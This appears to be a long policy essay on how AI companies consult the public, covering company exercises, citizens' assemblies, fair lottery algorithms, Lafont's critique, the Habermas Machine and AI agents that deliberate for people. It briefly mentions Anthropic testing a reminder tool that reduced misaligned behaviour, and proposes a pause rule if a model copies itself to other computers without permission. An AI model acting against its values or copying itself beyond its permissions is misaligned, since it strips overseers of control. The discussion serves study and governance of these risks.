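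In its interviews, Anthropic asked Claude users what AI should make possible, which is a question about research priorities, and let them answer in their own words. But they answered individually, without hearing from one another or having to choose between competing goals, and people who avoid Claude were not included. A wish for more free time also doesn't show whether Anthropic should work on faster office software or something else. Anthropic says it uses what it learns from such research to change Claude's behaviour, create new evaluations and improve its products, but it does not link any particular change to the interviews.

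#### An idea that became an experiment

Anthropic has also held a series of smaller discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups about what it means for an AI system to be good (Anthropic, *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, 2026).

One session influenced research. Scholars of neuroscience and character formation kept returning to how a mentor can help someone under pressure to act against their own values. Anthropic's researchers wondered whether a model might benefit from something similar, so they gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used it just before a consequential action, and misaligned behaviour became much rarer on several of the company's internal tests. The researchers don't yet know whether the reminder helped or whether the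 pause alone was enough.

Outside scholars gave Anthropic an idea for a safety experiment, which the company then ran. They had more influence over research than most participants in the larger exercises. But they were specialists whom Anthropic had invited, and the company decided which of their ideas to pursue. The experiment also cost little compared with training a new model.

### Inside the laboratories

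Earlier interviews with company staff help explain why public input so often leads only to a report. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine people who worked at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. They found that participation was piecemeal, gave the public no power to decide and had little lasting effect on the companies.

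The staff mostly favoured involving the public, but they lacked time, money and training, and often did not know who was responsible for it. One said that making language models truthful would be a higher priority. Another described being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. When companies asked outsiders for advice, they usually asked experts rather than lay people.

Groves and colleagues conducted only twelve interviews, too few to represent the whole industry. But they mostly chose people with an interest in public participation, and if even those people could name few examples, there probably weren't many. Participation was also limited in academic research. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 papers on participatory AI and found that most projects consulted people about particular features instead of letting them make the important design decisions.

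The interviews predate all the exercises described above, and some of the obstacles have since shrunk. Staff told Groves and her co-authors that companies had no incentive to publish what they learned from participation, but OpenAI has since released its participants' responses as a public dataset. Companies now also have teams whose job is to collect such views.

They also found that product teams got clear feedback because participants could picture what they were discussing. In one project, however, members of the public discussed the benefits and harms of AI models in general, and the company thought the results too vague to be useful. This is still one reason companies prefer to ask about behaviour. People can easily compare two answers from a chatbot, but would need much more help to compare two research programmes. The British nanotechnology dialogue gave its participants that help,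 so asking the public about research is possible.

### How far the companies have gone

On the IAP2 spectrum, almost all of these exercises belong at the second level, "consult", because the companies kept the decisions for themselves.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they could influence | IAP2 level | Clearest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grants, 2023–24 | Ten teams and the people they recruited | Methods of collecting public views | Consult | A new team |
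| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023–24 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for an experimental model | Collaborate in the experiment; consult on products | One principle in Claude 3's constitution |
| Meta's forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | Principles for chatbots | Consult | A published analysis |
| OpenAI's Model Spec exercise, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Answers to sensitive prompts | Consult | Changes to the Model Spec |
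| Forum on agents, 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | Uses of agents and safeguards | Consult | A published analysis |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2026 | Nearly 81,000 users | Hopes and fears about AI | Consult | A published analysis |
| Anthropic's dialogues, 2026 | Scholars, clergy and other specialists | Claude's character | Involve | A safety experiment |

Public exercises had an effect where the company was already revising a document and had someone whose job was to revise it, as at OpenAI and Anthropic. The quality of the discussion does not explain the difference, since Stanford's forums had balanced material, expert questioning and small groups, while OpenAI's participants ranked answers alone. Doubleday and Teubner also found that British research councils' dialogues worked best when organisers planned them around a particular decision.

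#### Who sets the pace

None of these exercises included a question about how fast a company should develop AI, although companies were deciding this in 2026. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (how well the model behaves as intended). Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

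Most Americans would probably welcome the six-week delay. But Anthropic chose its length and purpose without asking the 81,000 users whether six weeks was enough, and it can end the delay in the same way.

On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. The company had said in June that no single organisation should shape the future of AI. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) lists the public among those who should, along with governments, workers and researchers. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) also includes democratization among the company's principles. Someone who takes these statements at face value would expect OpenAI to ask the public about the limits too, since they matter far more than how ChatGPT criticises a conspiracy theory.

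AI companies cannot claim not to know what people think about the pace of development. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. It also quotes Altman as saying the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's agency. How much harm to accept is a value judgment, and on Kitcher's account AI experts have no special authority to make it.

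### Why the companies keep the agenda to themselves

DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* summarises a speech by the organisation's founder, Claudia Chwalisz, criticising the companies' exercises. She argues that the companies decide what people may discuss, are not bound by the advice, and often use weak procedures, such as meeting only online, drawing narrow samples and excluding people who know little about AI. She regards the exercises as useful building blocks, but asks whether deliberation can ever provide real oversight of the organisation that commissions it.

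The third criticism is the easiest to address, and it applies to some exercises more than others. In 2023, Anthropic could have included people unfamiliar with AI and taught them the basics, as the Belgian panel did. The first two criticisms are about power, and companies have reasons for resisting them that deserve an answer.

#### Trade secrets

A company that explains its next model to 500 strangers risks a competitor hearing about it. One person Groves and her co-authors interviewed thought that even details of how a company consults the public could count as intellectual property.

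But companies share secrets with outsiders when they want to. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised independent evaluators access similar to that of their own employees, and a small panel could sign the same kind of confidentiality agreement. Many questions about the agenda don't require secrets. People could discuss how much of a company's computing power should go to safety research without seeing any code, provided the company told them the current share.

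#### Speed

Many of the staff Groves and her co-authors interviewed thought participation took too much time. But those in research teams, who worked outside strict product deadlines, had more freedom to try slower methods, such as designing a system together with its future users. So the objection that participation is too slow is weakest for the research agenda, which companies decide before there is a product to release. Anthropic's six-week delay would also have left time for a few weekends of discussion about what should happen before training resumed.

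#### Competition

If one company slowed down because participants told it to, its rivals might carry on and take its customers. This is a serious objection to letting a single company's panel decide how fast it develops AI. It is a weaker reason not to ask about other priorities, because a company that moved 1% of its researchers to tools for people with slurred speech would hardly fall behind.

Several companies could hold a panel together, as the forum on agents showed, but an agreement between competitors to slow down might violate antitrust law. Austin reports that the companies call this the main obstacle to cooperating on safety. The accord they signed at the White House in September 2026 seems to permit regular meetings about safety standards, but President Trump had threatened them with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development. A company that promised to follow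 a public vote for a slowdown would therefore take a legal and political risk.

Landemore and Tang report that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on the US government to support an international slowdown. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are meanwhile setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin points out that a federal agency oversees the stockbrokers' body, whereas the new authority would have no overseer.

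#### Duties to shareholders

Directors owe duties to the corporation, and some investors may object if outsiders redirect its money. One of Groves's interviewees said shareholders would not complain if a company never consulted the public. Another said years of bad headlines had affected neither the share price nor revenue.

American courts usually give directors wide discretion over business decisions, so the law is unlikely to stop them from taking the public's advice or setting aside a modest research budget. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's main business, so their directors must consider the public's interests as well as the shareholders'. Asking the public what it wants would help them show that they had done so. Letting the public make the final decision on a large investment would be harder to justify, because investors expected the directors to be responsible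 for their money.

### What would count as uptake

A company could go much further than consulting the public without giving it control of the whole budget. It could start by naming a decision it hasn't yet made, such as how to divide next year's research computing between making models more capable and making them safer. An organisation that the company can't dismiss halfway through would choose the participants by lottery and let them add options, including not doing something.

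The company would also have to write down its own plan beforehand, since otherwise nobody could tell whether the public's advice had changed it. Suppose a panel makes ten recommendations, seven of which the company had already planned to follow. If the company adopts one of the other three, it can truthfully announce that it accepted eight out of ten, but the panel changed only one of the three decisions it could have changed. By that measure, the relevant evidence of uptake at OpenAI is the changes it made where people disagreed with the Model Spec, not the 80% agreement.

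The board could promise either to comply with each recommendation within a fixed period or to publish its reasons for refusing. Anthropic has said it will report every year on how it serves the public, and it could include these replies in that report. The trust that elects most of its directors could then ask them about any recommendation they rejected without a good reason.

A reserved budget would give participants more power than a right to an answer would. One thousandth of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would be $17 million, a little less than the £15 million that the British research council attached to its dialogue on nanotechnology. If a panel chose how to spend that money and the company could refuse only on grounds of law or safety, the exercise would reach the top level of the IAP2 spectrum, though only for 0.1% of the company's revenue that quarter.

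Such promises are worth little if a company can withdraw them as easily as Google dropped its pledge on weapons. A contract with the independent organiser would make them harder to withdraw. A law could also require the largest developers to hold a panel and reply to it before they begin a very expensive training run. This would take companies some time, but it would delay their rivals in the same country as well.

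## Can a small assembly speak for millions and keep pace with AI?

If a law required AI companies to hold a panel of a few dozen people before a very expensive training run, the companies would have to wait for its answer. Critics doubt that so few people can speak for millions, or that they can answer in time for an industry that releases new models every few months.

### Who answers the letter

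Organisers of an assembly send invitations to addresses chosen by lottery, and the recipients decide whether to volunteer. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) puts typical response rates at 2% to 5%, and the rate for the jury in Baden-Württemberg was within that range. Graduates volunteer more often than other people, so organisers usually set quotas for education as well as for age, gender and region.

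Suppose 156 people volunteer for an assembly of 40, and 110 of them have degrees. If only 30% of the population has a degree, the organisers set a quota of 12 seats for graduates and 28 for everyone else. A graduate volunteer then has an 11% chance of a seat (12/110), compared with 61% for a non-graduate (28/46).

The assembly now has the right share of graduates, but its 28 non-graduates still come from the unusual minority who volunteered. Suppose half of all non-graduates trust scientists, and those who do are three times as likely to volunteer as those who don't. Then about 21 of the 28 will trust scientists, although 14 would match the population. The organisers could add a quota for trust, but they would have to think of every attitude that matters, and each new quota makes it harder to find 40 people who together satisfy them all. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*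 (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2020) found that, in a simulated population, quotas secured seats for the groups they named but did not treat other groups fairly.

### What forty people can't count

Even a perfect lottery with no refusals would leave a large sampling error. If half the population holds an opinion, the usual 95% margin for a random sample of n people is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

The margin of error for 40 people is about 15 percentage points either way, compared with three points for a poll of 1,000. If 24 of the 40 members (60%) vote to slow a line of research, support among the whole population, had everyone deliberated, could be anywhere from 45% to 75%. The vote therefore can't establish that most people would agree. The formula for this margin also assumes that members make up their minds separately, but an assembly is meant to have them deliberate together.

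A small assembly may include nobody from some minorities. If 2% of people have a condition that slurs their speech, a random sample of 40 has about a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) of including none of them. Organisers can invite people with the condition as witnesses, but they first have to realise that the subject concerns this group.

Deliberative polls with several hundred participants can give a reasonable statistical estimate of informed public opinion. An assembly of 40 is too small for that, so its recommendations have to rest on the reasons it gives. Suppose it advises against funding software that reads emotions from faces because the software will misjudge people with facial paralysis. Anyone can examine that argument, and its strength doesn't depend on whether 24 or 36 members accepted it.

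### A fairer lottery

Quotas also create a problem of fairness among the volunteers. Older selection programs picked members one at a time, avoiding anyone who seemed likely to break a quota later. Some volunteers had almost no chance as a result, especially those with several characteristics that were common among the volunteers. Flanigan and colleagues designed a replacement called LEXIMIN, which works roughly like this:

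1. The program finds some panels that meet every quota.
2. It decides how likely each panel should be to win the lottery, so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of a seat gets as high a chance as possible. It then does the same for the second lowest, and so on.
3. It looks for another panel that would make the chances more equal, adds it and recalculates. It stops when no such panel exists.
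4. It draws one panel at random, using those probabilities.

Flanigan and colleagues tested LEXIMIN on data from ten real assemblies. In the largest, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance of selection was 6.4%. The older program gave the least favoured volunteer a chance of at most 0.03%, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers converted the result into 1,000 numbered panels and picked one by drawing three digits live from lottery machines. Volunteers could look up how many panels included them, which makes it much harder for an organiser to favour anyone secretly.

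LEXIMIN makes chances only as equal as the quotas allow. In the invented example, it could not raise one graduate's chance above 11% without lowering another's, because 110 graduates share 12 seats. It also can't raise the chances of people who never answered the letter.

Volunteers can also improve their chance of selection by lying. In the example, a graduate who hid her degree would raise her chance from 11% to about 60%. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) reports that under LEXIMIN, some volunteers can guarantee themselves a seat by misreporting their characteristics.

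Another weakness of LEXIMIN is that it chooses from only a few panels, so some volunteers may nearly always serve together and others never. *Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) proposes giving every panel that meets the quotas the same chance of being chosen. This is like drawing 40 names from a hat and starting again until they fit the quotas. Doing that literally would take far too long, so the paper's program counts the possible panels and uses the counts to draw one directly. It worked for 78 of 86 real selection problems. Its panels tended to contain a wider variety of combinations of traits, such as young women without degrees, but volunteers' chances of selection were less equal than under LEXIMIN. A second version lets organisers set those chances in advance.

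### Lafont's objection

A fair lottery gives volunteers little to complain about, but it doesn't explain why anyone else should accept what the winners decide. The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks that nothing does. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, opposes letting assemblies make binding decisions, for roughly these reasons:

1. Supporters value an assembly as a mirror, because it resembles the public, and as a filter, because its members learn and reason before they judge.
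2. The filter spoils the mirror. Once members have changed their minds, they no longer think as the public does and can't claim to speak with its voice.
3. Supporters might say that the assembly deserves power because it judges better than the public. But experts might judge better still, so this is no reason to insist on a group that resembles the population.
4. They might say instead that it deserves power because its members are like everyone else. But people disagree about politics, and so will a representative assembly. A citizen has no reason to assume that the majority shares her values and the minority doesn't.
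5. A citizen who has to obey the majority therefore defers blindly.

Lafont uses "blind deference" to mean deferring to a decision with no reason to expect that it will match the one you would have made yourself with the relevant information. A translator who knows nothing about training data can follow her union's advice on it without deferring blindly, because she has reason to think the union shares her goals.

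#### Replies

Outsiders don't have to defer blindly to an assembly if it explains its reasons. In a 2011 deliberative poll in Japan, participants considered replacing the state pension with individual investment funds. Support fell from 69% to 29% once they had thought about bearing the investment risk themselves. Someone who wasn't there can understand that reason and decide whether it persuades her. Lafont would answer that this person is then trusting her own judgment instead of the assembly's. That seems right, so an assembly can be very useful without having any authority.

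Another reply relies on probability. If 28 members of a representative assembly vote one way and 12 the other, a citizen who has no idea where she stands has about a 70% chance of agreeing with the majority after the same discussions. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) makes a similar concession to the political theorist Robert Goodin, accepting that a citizen who defers to majority rule because it will most often give her what she wants is not deferring blindly. But the reply works badly for people who know that their needs are unusual. A woman with slurred speech can infer little about her own view from the average citizen's 70% chance. That figure is also very uncertain because the assembly has only 40 members.

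Jane Mansbridge, another political theorist, argues that deference isn't blind if citizens have authorised a body and can withdraw its power. Lafont replies that a country whose citizens authorised a dictator would not be a democracy merely because they could change their minds later. That is a good argument against replacing parliaments with assemblies, but it is too sweeping to apply to small, limited powers. Unelected scientists on grant panels already divide public money, and few people call that a dictatorship. A parliament could let a citizens' panel divide a modest research budget on similar terms.

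Lafont, who isn't against assemblies as such, thinks a minority could use an assembly's findings to challenge a settled majority, by showing that a cross-section of the public came round to the minority's view after hearing the evidence. This only works if other people notice the assembly. Hutton Ferris and Kniess (2026) observe in *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* that most assemblies get little media coverage and few citizens know about them. They also find no evidence so far that assemblies reliably lead to better policies, and suggest that officials who want to learn from people's experience could often interview patients or service users instead.

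The most ambitious answer is to let everyone deliberate. In 2004 Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which citizens would be paid to discuss public issues in local meetings of about 500 people. No country has tried it, largely because of the cost, but software might make something similar affordable.

### The Habermas Machine

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that language models could summarise, translate and moderate discussions among far more people than fit into an assembly, as long as people still do the judging. The best-known attempt is Google DeepMind's AI mediator, the Habermas Machine. Palomo Hernández describes how it works:

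1. Each member of a group privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts several statements for the whole group. A second model predicts how much each member will agree with each draft.
3. The members rank the most promising drafts, and the system combines their rankings to find a winner.
4. Each member writes a criticism of the winning statement. The system produces revised versions, and the members rank those.

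Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator with 5,734 people in Britain. Groups were less divided after using the mediator, but not after their members had only shared opinions. The team found the same effect in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members resembled the British population. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They found the AI's statements clearer, but the two did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority's position.

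A preference of 56% to 44% is modest, but it is impressive for a tool that can serve thousands of groups at once, because trained mediators are scarce.

Critics object less to the tool's results than to the idea of deliberation behind it. Members write but never speak to one another, so nobody has to answer a question or look at the person who disagrees. Palomo Hernández also points out that a language model generated the candidate questions and that the designers removed those likely to provoke extreme or offensive comments. Such filtering is sensible in an experiment but would be a serious fault in an assembly on AI, where someone could get an awkward question about the industry removed by calling it provocative.

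A system that searches for agreement can also produce statements too vague to guide a decision. Nearly everyone could endorse "AI research should benefit society and proceed responsibly", including people who want to double the research budget and people who want to abolish it. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, suggest using such summaries to help a public see where it might go, and warn against using them to make binding decisions.

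### Agents that deliberate for people

Under a newer proposal, people would not have to take part in the discussion either. An AI agent would interview each person and then argue on their behalf with other people's agents. A team from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested the idea in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026).

The team first had agents draft policy text on behalf of invented people. The agents agreed at the first opportunity every time, and the invented people were easily satisfied. To create real conflict, the team instead had agents divide an entire budget among four priorities, so more for one meant less for another. On privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data.

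#### What 746 people thought of it

The team then recruited 746 Americans, using quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each person took part in dividing three AI safety budgets, one by each of these methods, in random order:

| Method | What the participant did | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argued in person with four AI agents playing invented people | 7.6 |
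| Agent as representative | Gave an interview to an agent, which then argued with the other four | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI system, which set the budget alone | 6.1 |

Most participants preferred to speak for themselves. But agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The remaining difference in perceived fairness was not statistically significant.

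The 68% figure depends on how one measures satisfaction. It matches the results of a questionnaire participants filled in after each method. In the direct comparison in the table, agents closed 0.8 points of the 1.5-point gap, or about 53%.

No participants in the study by Anthis and colleagues deliberated with other people, so it can't show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly. When asked to imagine a discussion with other people, participants were evenly split. They changed their preferred budgets slightly less when an agent spoke for them than when one didn't, by an average of 13.9 percentage points instead of 15.4. Someone represented by an agent isn't there to hear the arguments that might have changed her mind. One participant felt that the agent had been "steamrolled".

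#### How to win an argument between agents

In a separate experiment, the team ran 5,947 budget discussions among agents representing invented people and varied the agents' instructions. They measured a person's influence by how closely the final budget matched the one she wanted. Suppose she wants to split the money 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% among four priorities, and the group settles on 25% for each. The differences of 15, 5, 5 and 15 points add up to 40. Subtracting half of that from 100 gives a match of 80%.

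People had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, to cooperate less or to state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later also did better. Instructions to argue more logically made no significant difference, which is discouraging for anyone who hoped agents would achieve Habermas's ideal of rational argument.

Organisers could limit the length of messages and rotate the speaking order, and Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a speaking budget. Stubbornness is harder to limit. If participants learn that uncooperative agents win, everyone will have a reason to send one, and the discussion will become the kind of bargaining that Apel refused to accept as moral justification. Four-fifths of the participants were moderately or extremely worried about people manipulating the system.

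### Who controls the tools

The choice of model also affected the result. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on models from four other companies, and those based on Mistral's had the least. If people bring their own agents, those who can pay for the most persuasive model may get more of what they want. If the organiser supplies the agents, people depend on the organiser's choice of model.

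That choice is especially awkward when the subject is AI. In the experiment with human participants, Google's Gemini model represented people and wrote the budgets. If a panel used the same arrangement to decide whether Google should slow its research, Google's model would interview the citizens, argue for them and write down what they had decided. The result could favour Google even if no one cheated, because the model might summarise enthusiasm more fluently than unease. Canada's government took a similar risk when it used AI companies' models to sort comments on AI strategy.

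Palomo Hernández suspects that the Habermas Machine also serves as marketing, because a public that sees AI reduce political divisions may demand less regulation of it. The same would be true of any beneficial product. This is a reason for people without a stake in the industry to repeat the experiments, but it doesn't make the results wrong.

Anthis and colleagues point out that agents could discuss confidential information that a company would never show to the public. This would get round the objection about trade secrets, but it would make control of the agents even more important, because a citizen would have to accept a conclusion based on evidence she could not see, from an agent she could not check. That would be a very clear case of blind deference in Lafont's sense. A few human members who had signed confidentiality agreements would be slower but easier to believe.

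To make the work less secret, an independent organiser could run an openly available model on its own computers and publish the instructions it gave the model. It could also put the same comments through models from several rival companies. If the output from one company's model showed much less opposition to AI than the rest, people would know to check the original comments.

### Months against model releases

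The Baden-Württemberg project took 14 months from its launch to the handover of its recommendations. Belgium's panel took about three months from its first weekend to its final ceremony, not counting recruitment. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. An assembly that began by studying GPT-5 could easily have reported after GPT-5.2 was released.

Money isn't the main obstacle. Hutton Ferris and Kniess put the cost of a consensus conference at £30,000 to £100,000. Four a year would therefore cost at most £400,000, a tiny sum for a large AI company.

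Finding members, preparing material and waiting for a reply take up much of an assembly's time, and organisers can shorten all three. A standing panel would have trained members ready when a question came up. Brussels and Paris already have permanent assemblies. Members would need to rotate, because the longer they serve, the less they resemble the public. The discussions are harder to shorten. Enríquez and colleagues argue that people need time to understand one another and revise their beliefs, and that AI should help them get information without rushing their thinking.

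#### Which questions can wait

An assembly doesn't have to keep up with every model, because many decisions about research last much longer than a model does.

| Decision | Rough time available | What an assembly could do |
|---|---|---|
| How to divide a public research budget over several years | Many months | Compare the aims and recommend priorities |
| Whether to build a very large data centre, and for what research | A year or more before it opens | Recommend uses and conditions, or advise against it |
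| Whether to begin a particular training run | Weeks | Set conditions beforehand, with a standing panel for unexpected cases |
| How to deal with a model that is behaving dangerously | Hours or days | Agree on emergency rules beforehand and review what happened |

Conditions work best if they refer to what a system can do rather than to a product's name, because a rule about GPT-5 is outdated once GPT-5.2 is released. For example, a rule that a company must pause if a model can copy itself to other computers without permission would also apply to later models, although specialists would have to design the test.

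Irreversible decisions deserve the longest wait, even when companies call them urgent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a training run by three months costs its developer $300 million, and that an assembly has a 10% chance of preventing a mistake that would cost society $5 billion. Waiting saves society $500 million on average, more than the delay costs. But the developer pays for the delay, while most of the harm would fall on other people, so the developer has an incentive to say there is no time. The calculation also assumes that no rival makes the same mistake in the meantime, so a rule for all developers would achieve more than one company waiting alone.

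Companies also plan further ahead than their release dates suggest, ordering chips and starting to build data centres long before their largest training runs begin. An assembly that opened when construction started would probably finish before the computers were ready.
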